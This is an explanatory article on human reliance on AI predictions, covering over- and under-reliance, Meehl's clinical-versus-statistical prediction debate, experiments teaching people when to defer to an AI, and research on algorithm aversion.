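# When people should defer to an AI's prediction and when they should rely on their own judgement

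## The choice between one's own judgement and an AI's prediction

People increasingly make decisions using both their own prediction and a machine's. A radiologist reads a scan that software has also analyzed, and a bank officer can check a model's estimate of whether an applicant will repay a loan. When the two predictions disagree, the person usually has to pick one. Social scientists were comparing human predictions with those of simple formulas in the 1920s, and the comparison now extends to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

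A person and an AI can each try to answer the same question, but only one final decision counts. The question has a correct answer, though it may become known only later. The AI may be anything from a points table that a clerk adds up by hand to a neural network. Questions without a correct answer are harder to study. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that no benchmark exists to show that people relied too much on a chatbot for life choices or ethical judgements.

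*Deference* means accepting the AI's answer as one's own final answer on a case. In an *advice setting*, the person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. Most experiments use this setup, which researchers borrowed from older work on human advice, where a "judge" hears from an "advisor" before deciding. In *delegation*, the person defers in advance by handing over the case before seeing the AI's answer. They can't check whether the answer looks odd before deferring, so they have to decide based on the case itself and what they know about the AI.

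In studies of AI advice, some experimenters ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, while others show the AI's answer at once. Asking first lets the experimenter see what the advice changed. But *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) notes that many real workplaces have no such first step, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it.

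Suppose a woman leaving work looks at the sky to judge whether it will rain, and also has a forecast on her phone's weather app. If the app forecasts dry weather, she leaves her umbrella behind because of it, and it rains, she has shown *over-reliance*, which is following the AI when it is wrong. If the app correctly forecasts rain but she trusts the blue sky instead, she has shown *under-reliance*, which is rejecting the AI when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* is following the app when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Complementarity* is judged over many days, and means that she and the app together predict the weather correctly more often than either would alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that the pair do better than the AI alone.

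### Misuse and disuse

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on automation, which studied how pilots, ships' crews and plant operators decided when to leave a machine running and when to take over. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the ways this goes wrong. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor a system badly. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation, and its common cause is frequent false alarms, which occur when designers forget how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm that never misses it also sounds in one per cent of the normal hours, about ten alarms in eleven are false. Ignoring that alarm is usually reasonable, but an operator who learns to do so will miss the real fault when it occurs.

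*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost much of the potential benefit. The paper also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, since an operator can trust a system but not have time to switch it on.

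Ibrahim and colleagues treat misuse as over-reliance and disuse as under-reliance, and they count both accepting a wrong answer and delegating unwisely as over-reliance. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and the other two judged reliance by whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. The choice of definition matters when the person's first answer and the AI's are both wrong. If the woman expects a dry walk, the app predicts one too, and she gets wet, she has over-relied by the first definition, even though the app didn't change her expectation.

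### The rule for a single case

An ideal decision-maker would defer on a case when the AI's expected loss, given everything the person can observe, is lower than the expected loss of the person's own answer. Loss is whatever a wrong answer costs, and expected loss is that cost averaged over the possible truths, each weighted by its probability. Write $h$ for the person's answer, $a$ for the AI's, $y$ for the truth and $v$ for everything the person can observe. The rule is then to defer when

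$$E[L(a,y)\mid v] < E[L(h,y)\mid v].$$

In an advice setting, $v$ includes the AI's answer, but under delegation it does not, so the person has to average over the answers the AI might give. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of reliance on a decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks the answer with the better expected payoff.

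When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If either mistake would be equally bad, the person should defer when the AI's chance of being right is above one half. The threshold changes when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a weather app forecasts rain, a woman expects none, and getting soaked would be nine times as bad for her as carrying an umbrella for nothing. She should follow the app whenever the chance of rain is above one in ten, even if the app is probably wrong.

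The rule applies to each case separately, so it can favour the predictor that is less accurate on average when the person has some reason to think the other is wrong. Comparing only average accuracy would instead support always following the more accurate predictor.

### A hundred cases

To see how much there is to gain, suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and every mistake is equally serious.

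| Who is right | Cases | Person alone | AI alone | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the person | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 100 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The two give the same answer on 70 of the cases, so the choice between them matters only for the 30 disagreements. Someone who picked the right side every time would score 90. Someone who flipped a coin over each disagreement would get 15 of them right on average and score 75. That is better than the person alone but worse than always deferring, which gets 20 right. To do better than always deferring, the person has to choose correctly in more than 20 of the 30, so choosing somewhat better than chance isn't enough.

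The same calculation can start from the AI's score of 80. Each override adds one to the score if the person is right and subtracts one if the person is wrong, so overriding raises the total only if more than half of the overrides are right. A person who knows only the totals should expect an override to be right one time in three, and should therefore never override the AI.

An observable sign of who is more likely to be right in a disagreement could change that. Suppose nine of the 30 disagreements are of a recognisable type, on which the person is right seven times and the AI twice. On the other 21, the AI is right 18 times and the person three. The best rule is then for the person to keep their own answer on the nine and defer on the rest, which scores 60 + 7 + 18 = 85. They can't reliably gain the remaining five points, up to 90, because nothing they can observe identifies those cases.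 Guo and colleagues measure people against an attainable standard like this one. Their floor is the score from always following whichever of the two is more accurate overall, here 80, and their ceiling is the best score anyone could achieve with the available information, here 85.

They also distinguish between following the AI too often or too rarely when it and the person disagree, and following it at the right rate but in the wrong cases. Someone who overrode the AI on nine disagreements picked at random would follow it exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but would score 77 on average, eight points lower. All of that loss comes from poor *discrimination*, the ability to tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

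Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of ten decisions, seven of which an AI gets right. A person who follows seven of its recommendations and overrides three may end up with 10, 8, 6 or 4 correct answers, depending on which three they override. They also show that a person who follows fewer than 40 per cent of the recommendations of a 70 per cent accurate AI cannot beat it, because even if they catch all its mistakes, they will have rejected a larger number of correct answers. With a 90 per cent accurate AI the threshold rises to 80 per cent, so the more accurate the AI is, the fewer recommendations a person can override and still outperform it.

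The example also shows why Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. A person who always defers in the 100 cases accepts 20 wrong answers and rejects no correct ones. Scoring by outcome counts all 20 errors as over-reliance, which suggests that the person should be more sceptical. But unless the person can tell which disagreements the AI is likely to have wrong, more scepticism would lower their score. Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in published experiments, where a team's performing worse than the AI alone suggests that it relied on the AI too little, yet most of its errors are counted as accepting wrong advice. They define over-reliance instead as following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. The outcome-based terms are still more common and describe what happened well enough, but they are a poor guide to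 what the person should have done.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The classic evidence on whether people or formulas predict better on average comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains how narrow Meehl's question was. It concerned predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. The clinician and the formula receive the same machine-readable information. The clinician combines it in their head, while the formula follows fixed steps based on past frequencies.

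The earliest study Meehl found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, and added up the points. He then compared the totals with two prison psychiatrists' forecasts for 1,000 men. The psychiatrists were correct for 85 and 80 per cent of the men they thought unlikely to violate parole, and for 30 and 51 per cent of those they thought likely to violate it. A cut-off of ten points was correct for 86 per cent of the men it classed as unlikely to violate parole and 51 per cent of those it classed as likely to. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the points gave a forecast for every man.

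Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons in 2000. Mechanical prediction was better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of them, about level with the clinicians in 48 per cent, and clearly worse in fewer than 6 per cent. Of the 48 comparisons that Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed in 2006, 52 per cent favoured the statistical method, 38 per cent were about even and 10 per cent favoured the clinician. Ties are common in both reviews, so part of the case for using a formula is that it seldom does worse than a clinician.

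Recht thinks the result is close to true by definition. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people with identical recorded data reoffend. If the score is the share of correct predictions, the best strategy is to predict that all of them will reoffend. Exceptions that a clinician makes without further information will be wrong more often than right. When the data are fixed and the score is an average, the best method is to count how often each outcome occurs among people with the same data, so a formula based on accurate counts will be hard to beat.

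Critics at the time objected to using counts of past cases to predict what one person will do. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that an 80 per cent reoffending rate among delinquents from broken homes does not give any one of them an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, since each either will or will not. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered similar objections in medicine by arguing that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be worthless too. Hill's reply seems right but incomplete. A clinician's judgement and a formula's prediction both depend on other cases, and the question still to be settled is which other cases resemble this one.

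In Meehl's best-known example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that should put the chance near zero, because the table does not take the injury into account. A *broken-leg case* is one in which the person knows a decisive fact that the formula or AI does not take into account, and it is the classic ground for overriding a formula. It fits the ideal rule exactly, because the person can observe the fact, and the fact moves Glotz out of the group that the table describes and into a much smaller one with a very different rate. It also falls outside Meehl's comparison, in which both sides had the same information.

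Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things, but he wanted the exceptions checked. If a clinician insists that this patient is different, someone should look up how often the clinician has been right when making that claim, and ignore the claim if that record is worse than the table's. "Always the actuary will have the final word," he wrote at the end of the book. In the example of the 100 cases, the test is whether the good overrides outnumber the bad ones. Overrides based on a leg in plaster would pass easily, but those based on a feeling that a parole applicant is sincere might not, though the clinician may be just as sure of them.

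Meehl did not want to do away with clinicians, whom he thought indispensable for open-ended questions. Formulas can also fail at the predictions they were designed to make, because they rely on the future resembling the past, and populations change. Recht notes that some medical risk assessments stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years. A doctor who knows that a score dates from a different population has a reason to doubt it for every patient, even when nothing about the patient is unusual. Recht also has reservations about relying on averages. Doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no score records, and for the person whose treatment or parole is at stake, the individual effect matters more than the average effect.

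## The question-answering experiment that measured deference

In the example of the 100 cases, a person who could recognise when they were likely to be right in a disagreement with the AI scored five points more than one who always deferred. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) tested whether people can learn to recognise such cases. Their experiment, first reported in 2021, taught crowd workers where an AI was reliable, then let them choose whether to answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI. The questions they kept and those they handed over were scored separately. The taught workers did better than untaught ones on the questions they kept, but their choice of which to hand over was little better than chance.

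### A model of the decision to defer

The researchers treat the person as two components. A *predictor* produces the person's own answer to each question, and a *rejector* decides whether to use that answer or the AI's. The rejector outputs 1 when the person accepts the AI's answer and 0 when the person answers alone. It represents the person's *mental model of the AI*, which is their beliefs about where the AI is reliable. The researchers assume that the person already knows the subject, so teaching changes only the rejector.

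Before any teaching, the rejector follows a prior rule, $g_0$. A plausible one is to defer whenever one feels unsure of one's own answer, whatever the AI is like. Each teaching example then adds a remembered case with the right action attached. When a new case $v$ arrives, the person recalls the taught examples that resemble it closely enough and lets them vote, with closer examples counting for more:

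$$r(v)=\begin{cases}\text{weighted vote of the similar taught examples} & \text{if there are any}\\ g_0(v) & \text{if there are none}\end{cases}$$

Computer scientists call this a nearest-neighbour rule. The researchers chose it because some cognitive research suggests that people decide by recalling similar experiences. It is hard to know which experiences count as similar. Someone who sees the AI fail on a question about wild flowers might conclude that it fails on flowers, on plants or on science in general. In the model, the person sets a radius around each example and applies the lesson to everything inside it. A radius that is too small makes the lesson useless for new questions, while one that is too large leads the person to apply it where the opposite action is right.

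### Choosing the examples

An algorithm picks the teaching examples from a pool of questions with known answers. For each question, the right action is to defer if the AI has the lower expected loss and to rely on one's own judgement if the person does. The algorithm builds the teaching set greedily, starting with no examples. At each step, it tries every pair of an example and a radius on a simulated learner and keeps the pair that most reduces the learner's total loss. In the strict version, which the researchers used with real workers, all the questions inside an example's radius must have the same right action.

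A greedy search can miss the best set, because it never reconsiders an earlier choice. The researchers proved a limit on how much this can cost. Write $L(\varnothing)$ for the learner's loss with the prior rule alone, $L(D^*)$ for the loss after the best possible set of a given size, and $L(D)$ for the loss after the greedy set of that size. Then

$$L(D)\le\left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)L(D^*)+\tfrac{1}{e}L(\varnothing).$$

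Since $1/e$ is about 0.37, the greedy set achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible improvement. If a learner would make 20 errors with the prior rule and the best nine examples would cut that to five, nine greedily chosen examples would leave at most 10.5. The proof relies on diminishing returns, since an example adds less when the learner already has others like it. The guarantee covers only the strict version and assumes the learner always acts on what the examples teach.

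The researchers also simulated a learner who was more accurate than the AI but deferred to it too often. With only the prior rule for when to defer, this learner's accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below that of the best deferral rule, and 30 teaching examples cut the gap to 6.4 points. The gap was 6.9 points when the algorithm choosing the examples lacked the learner's prior rule, but 13.5 when it lacked information about where the learner made mistakes. With the real workers, the algorithm had neither, so it could not tailor the examples to any worker's strengths and weaknesses.

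### The four teaching steps and the test

Workers went through four steps for each teaching example. In the researchers' illustration, the worker first answers a question about which of two plant genera, *Nothoscordum* or *Callirhoe*, is native to more continents. The worker then learns whether that answer was right and sees the AI's answer. In the third step, the worker sees two contrasting questions that mark the edge of the region, along with ten typical words such as "shrubs" and "flowering". The AI gets the question about the chemistry of citrus fruit wrong and the one about an aquifer in Nebraska right. Finally, the worker writes a rule, here "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers, but not on geology or geography". The rules stayed on the screen during the test.

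The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset built on Wikipedia whose questions require the reader to combine facts from two paragraphs. To give even good readers a reason to want help, the researchers deleted one supporting sentence from each pair of paragraphs, but never the sentence containing the answer.

A leading HotpotQA model had only a few small regions of error, which would have made the workers' lessons hard to check. The researchers therefore simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others, after sorting the questions into 11 topics by computer. Few real systems have errors that divide so neatly by topic, so learning where this AI failed was unusually easy.

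The researchers recruited 150 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 50. One group received the full teaching, with nine examples. A comparison group was taught with LIME, a method that highlights the words that most influenced a model's answer. These workers solved nine examples, wrote lessons and then read nine more examples, but they saw no contrasting questions and no description of the region. The last group received no teaching.

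Every worker then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. For each question, the worker could either highlight an answer in the passage or press a button labelled "Let AI answer for you". The two taught groups could not see the AI's answer before pressing the button, so they were choosing whether to delegate. The researchers hid the answer from them because seeing it would have given them evidence beyond their lessons. The untaught group could see the answer, so they were choosing whether to take advice. No untaught group had the answer hidden, which makes it hard to separate the effect of teaching from the effect of seeing the answer.

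### What Defer F1 measures

Each answer received an F1 score for how well its words matched those of the correct answer. Precision, $P$, is the share of the given answer's words that appear in the correct answer, and recall, $R$, is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the given answer. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. If the correct answer is "New York City", the answer "New York" has a precision of 1, a recall of two-thirds and an F1 of 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100.

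The *AI-reliance rate* is the share of cases in which the person hands the answer to the AI, here by pressing the button. *Defer F1* is the average answer score on the cases the person hands over, and *Non-Defer F1* is the average on the cases they answer alone.

Defer F1 here is the percentage of handed-over questions on which the AI was right, because this AI's answers were either entirely right or worth nothing. Keeping questions that the AI would have answered correctly does not lower the score. A worker who hands over a single question, on which the AI is right, has a Defer F1 of 100 even after keeping the other six that the AI would have got right. An F1 score of the deferral decisions would be lower for that worker. Defer F1 can be mistaken for such a score because machine-learning researchers often use F1 to score yes-or-no decisions.

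The overall score is a weighted average of the two parts. With $q$ for the AI-reliance rate,

$$\text{Overall F1}=q\times\text{Defer F1}+(1-q)\times\text{Non-Defer F1}.$$

For the workers who drew accurate lessons from the teaching, this gives 0.533 × 53.4 + 0.467 × 73.9, or about 63, close to the 62.8 the researchers report. The margins in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Group | AI-reliance rate (%) | Defer F1 | Non-Defer F1 | Overall F1 |
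|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full teaching, all 50 | 55.2 | 50.7 ± 4.7 | 67.6 ± 4.7 | 58.2 ± 3.4 |
| Full teaching, 25 with accurate lessons | 53.3 | 53.4 ± 6.7 | 73.9 ± 6.2 | 62.8 ± 4.7 |
| Full teaching, 25 without | 58.9 | 50.0 ± 6.8 | 60.6 ± 7.1 | 53.5 ± 4.9 |
| Comparison course | 45.4 | 48.1 ± 5.3 | 56.9 ± 4.6 | 52.9 ± 3.4 |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 48.9 | 57.8 ± 4.9 | 57.6 ± 4.7 | 57.6 ± 3.4 |

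Someone who pressed the button at random would have an average Defer F1 of 46.7, because the AI was right on seven in every 15 questions. Handing over exactly the questions that the AI would get right would give a score of 100. The fully taught workers scored 50.7, which is much closer to the random score than to the perfect one.

The taught group's Non-Defer F1 was ten points higher than the untaught group's, a statistically significant difference, but its Defer F1 was seven points lower. Mozannar and colleagues concluded that teaching helps people know when not to defer but doesn't help them know when to defer. The two differences nearly cancel out, so the groups' overall scores are almost equal. In MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant’s predictions?*, Mozannar took this to mean that taught workers could simulate the AI's answer as well as if they had seen it. The separate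 scores don't support that, because the two groups reached similar totals in different ways.

All the groups scored higher than the AI's 46.7, which was low because the researchers had made the AI wrong on more than half of the test. They did not measure how well workers did without any AI, so the experiment can't establish complementarity. A higher Non-Defer F1 may also partly reflect workers choosing easier questions to answer themselves.

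### Accurate lessons and poor deferrals

The researchers read the workers' lessons without looking at their test scores. They counted a lesson as accurate if it stated that the AI was good or bad at the example's topic. Of the 50 fully taught workers, 25 wrote an accurate lesson for each example, 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow or that concerned the type of question instead of its topic, and 11 wrote nothing comprehensible. In the comparison course, only 14 of 50 workers wrote accurate lessons.

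Workers with accurate lessons scored nine points higher overall than the other fully taught workers. They also took 0.54 minutes per question, compared with 0.68. The lessons may not have caused the difference, since good readers are likely to write better rules and to answer more questions correctly.

Even these 25 workers had a Defer F1 of 53.4. The lower end of its confidence interval is 46.7, the same as the average score from pressing the button at random. The researchers concluded that people with accurate lessons often did not follow them. MIT News called it a puzzle that people who know the AI should be right won't act on their own mental model.

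The scores suggest that workers erred more by handing over questions they should have kept than by stubbornly keeping questions they should have handed over, contrary to the impression that description gives. Workers with accurate lessons handed over about eight questions each, when the AI was right on seven. Of those eight, the AI was right on about 4.3 and wrong on 3.7. Choosing eight at random would have given 3.7 right and 4.3 wrong, so these workers beat chance by only about half a question. They handed over roughly the right number of questions but were poor at choosing which ones.

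These workers also lost different numbers of points from the two kinds of mistake. They kept about 2.7 of the questions that the AI would have got right. If they answered those as well as the other questions they kept, they lost about 0.7 of a question's worth of points. They earned nothing on the 3.7 questions that they handed over when the AI was wrong. If they had answered those equally well, they would have gained about 2.8 questions' worth. That is probably an overestimate, because people tend to hand over questions they find hard, but it suggests that they could lose more points through over-reliance than through under-reliance.

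### Whether the workers knew and did not act

The untaught group's Defer F1 was seven points higher, but this difference reveals little about the effect of teaching, because pressing the button meant something different in each setting. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that an untaught worker who saw that the AI agreed with their own answer could press the button to avoid highlighting the text. Answers on which a person and an AI agree are more likely to be right, so these presses would raise Defer F1 without any skill at choosing when to defer.

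The workers with accurate lessons may also have failed to recognise a question's topic. The example about plant genera involves both flowers and continents, so a worker whose rule was that the AI is bad at flowers and good at geography could reasonably have applied either half of it. A computer had sorted the questions into topics by the similarity of their text, and a reader might have sorted them differently. A worker who followed the rule for the wrong topic would have misclassified the question without ignoring the rule.

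Gaps in the teaching explain less. The nine examples did not cover two of the 11 topics. If all topics were equally common, about 2.7 of the 15 test questions would come from those two. If a worker followed every lesson perfectly but deferred to the AI on every untaught question, and the AI got all of those wrong, their Defer F1 would still be about 72, well above 53.4.

A more serious possibility is that workers knowingly defer when they have no answer of their own. If a worker expects the AI to be wrong but can't find the answer, deferring carries no penalty and saves time. That would lower Defer F1 without changing the overall score. The deleted sentences made some questions hard or impossible to answer from the passage, which gave workers a reason to let the AI try. Workers may also have kept some questions that the AI would have got right because they were sure of their own answers and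 had little to gain by deferring. Keeping the questions they felt sure about and deferring on the rest would produce a high Non-Defer F1 and a Defer F1 near chance, which matches these workers' results. The teaching was meant to improve on this same prior rule.

The experiment shows that people can have correct written rules in front of them and still defer almost indiscriminately. It doesn't show that they looked at a particular question, expected the AI to be right and refused its help, which is the case that psychological theories of distrust try to explain. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback about an AI can fail to improve reliance. People's stated beliefs may not change, they may change too little, or they may change while behaviour stays the same. Only the last is a gap between knowing and deferring. To detect it, an experimenter has to ask people whether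 they expect the AI to be right on a question and then see what they do with that question, but Mozannar and colleagues had only their workers' general rules.

### Training on rules written by an algorithm

Half of the taught workers had failed to write accurate lessons, so the next version of the training gave people ready-made rules. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a system called IntegrAI to write these rules. It uses records of people doing a task alone and with the AI to find groups of similar cases in which they rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group. To make the description more precise, the system finds cases outside the group that seem to fit it and cases inside that don't, then prompts the language model to revise it. A finished rule might be to ignore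 the AI on pictures of a highway at night.

*Onboarding* teaches people these rules before they start work. A person does the task on an example from one of the groups, with the AI's answer visible, and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the rule, more examples, and how accurate people and the AI are on that group. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong. All participants, including those without onboarding, first saw a card describing the AI and its average accuracy.

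The researchers tried the system on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a blurred road picture contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-3.5-turbo also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. During the test, some participants saw recommendations to use or ignore the AI on the case in front of them.

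| Condition | Traffic lights, % correct | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Onboarding | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Onboarding and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Simpler onboarding without described rules | 80.4 | not tested |

On traffic lights, onboarding raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.4 percentage points, and the difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. On average, the trained people also scored higher than either the AI or people alone, which is complementarity, but the researchers tested only the difference from the untrained group. On MMLU, onboarding made no difference.

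It is less clear that the rules themselves produced the gain, much of which may have come from practice with the AI. Several descriptions of the road pictures were so general that they fitted most city streets and highways in most weather. The simpler onboarding, which offered practice and feedback but no descriptions, reached 80.4 per cent, 2.2 points below the full version. With about 50 people in each group, that difference is too small to show that the full version was better.

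Recommendations changed behaviour more than accuracy. On the traffic-light task, trained people who saw recommendations pressed the "Use AI Answer" button on 66.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 25.5 per cent for trained people who didn't, yet they were less accurate. The button is again an imperfect measure of deference, because people could see the AI's answer and choose the same one by hand. According to MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, recommendations without training made people perform worse. That matches the results only on the MMLU task, where accuracy fell by about five points, and the difference was not significant after correction. On the traffic-light task, people who got recommendations without training did slightly better than people who had only the AI.

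### Why training failed on the exam questions

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues suspected that training did not help on MMLU because the AI was so much more accurate than the people and its explanations were convincing. The untrained people were already scoring 75 per cent, two points above the AI. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for a fault in the training itself. They first checked whether the AI's errors followed teachable patterns, and found that they did. GPT-3.5-turbo got at least one question wrong for every two it got right in every mathematics subject they examined and in two health subjects.

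The descriptions were the weak point. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate how well automatically written descriptions matched the known patterns, on a scale from 1 to 5. IntegrAI's descriptions averaged 3.25 at best across several models and datasets. A simpler method, showing a language model the AI's mistakes and asking what they had in common, often produced ratings close to 4. One rule taught in the 2023 study covered "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which is too broad to help anyone decide when to ignore the AI.

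Stringham and colleagues also doubted that teaching should be judged by the accuracy of final answers. Someone may correctly expect the AI to fail and still defer because they can't answer the question either, as the workers in the 2021 experiment may have done. The researchers therefore asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI on each of the same 20 MMLU questions before and after learning the rules from the 2023 study. After teaching, the choices of 18 participants matched the AI's successes and failures better, and the average improvement was large.

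The gain was uneven across subjects. The share of correct judgements rose from 13 to 87 per cent on questions about global facts, but fell from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning and from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied rules that did not clearly fit the questions. This supports the suspicion that some of the workers in 2021 knew the rules but misjudged which questions those rules covered. The study had no untaught group for comparison. Participants also never had to answer the questions, so the study measured what they knew about the AI but not how they would have acted on that knowledge.

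### When people do act on what they learn

Other experiments have found that experience with an AI can change how people use its advice. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices learned to diagnose cancer either with or without an AI's help. Those who had trained with the AI were later more likely to follow its correct recommendations. They also overrode its wrong recommendations more often in an analysis that counted the AI as diagnosing cancer only when it gave a probability of 95 per cent or more. These novices could see the AI's advice before deciding, so they could use both the recommendation and what they knew about how the AI tended to answer.

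In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people carry out a simulated surveillance mission with an AI. Some first read documentation about the AI, some practised with it, and the rest had no preparation. Those who read the documentation were the quickest to adopt sophisticated ways of dividing the work, but they became too cautious to achieve high scores. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and free exploration.

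Feedback also affects how much people defer, and the workers in the 2021 experiment had none during their test. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the correct answer after each round needed only a few rounds to match their reliance on a language model to its accuracy. Outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late, as with financial or career advice, so people have less chance to learn from it.

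*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy relate to their deference. In its experiment, 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI had a different fixed accuracy on each task. People reported how accurate they thought it was and chose whether to use its output or act on their own. Those beliefs were the main predictor of their choices, ahead of their confidence in themselves.

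The beliefs were often wrong. Biswas and colleagues compared them with those of an ideal learner who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. People revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the ideal learner. If the AI's record should have raised an estimate of its accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent, they would typically have raised it to about 60. They also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. A belief that was ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief three or four points higher on the next, although the AI's accuracy on grammar gave no information about its accuracy on travel plans. In the terms of the 2021 model, they had drawn the radius around their experience too wide, and they acted on the resulting beliefs.

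## Why people reject a forecaster they know to be better

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's choices mostly followed their beliefs about the AI, even when those beliefs were wrong. But in earlier forecasting research, some people bet money on their own predictions even though they believed a statistical model would do better. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies to find out what causes it.

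### Betting on a model after seeing it err

In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applications and predicted how successful each student had been, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before choosing between their own forecasts and the model's, some made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, some saw how the model did on 15 students, some did both, and the rest did neither.

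Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They made this choice once, before any of the forecasts, so choosing the model meant delegating all ten forecasts to it.

In the paid round, the model was off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants, and betting on it would have earned $1.78 instead of $1.38. Seeing it perform still made people much less likely to choose it. The test statistics imply that the share who chose the model was roughly 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both its forecasts and their own than among people who had seen no model forecasts.

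Of the 90 people who saw both forecasters, some had beaten the model in practice and so had a reason to choose themselves. The model had done better than 61 of them, and even those 61 chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Across all five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Four of the studies included a comparison group that had not seen the model perform, and in three of these, people who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than the comparison group. The exception was a study where people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. A larger repetition of that study, with 1,036 people, did find a drop, even though the model's errors were only about half the size of the participants'.

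In the last study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a previous participant's. People who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves 17. The true figures were about six and two. People who had seen both perform expected 16 and nine, which was still too high but closer. However, they still expected the model to do better than they would, so their lower estimates gave them no reason to bet on themselves.

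Many people bet against the model even though they thought it was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among people who believed this, 45 per cent of those who had seen the model perform bet against it, compared with 37 per cent of those who hadn't. They reported their beliefs after placing the bet, when they had a reason to give answers that justified it, so the true mismatch between beliefs and bets may be larger. These results come closer than anything in the teaching experiment to showing that people reject a forecaster they know to be better.

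People who were equally confident in the model and the human also tended to choose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. Most people seem to want the model to be clearly better before they will choose it.

### Perfect forecasts and the ability to learn

In the 2015 study, people in every condition thought the model more likely to be exactly right. This counts against the explanation that people hope for a perfect forecast and think only a human can make one. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later found that people will accept a higher risk of very bad human forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, especially when outcomes are uncertain, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*. That can't account for the airline results, because the model was more likely to be exactly right, so people willing to take that risk should have chosen it too.
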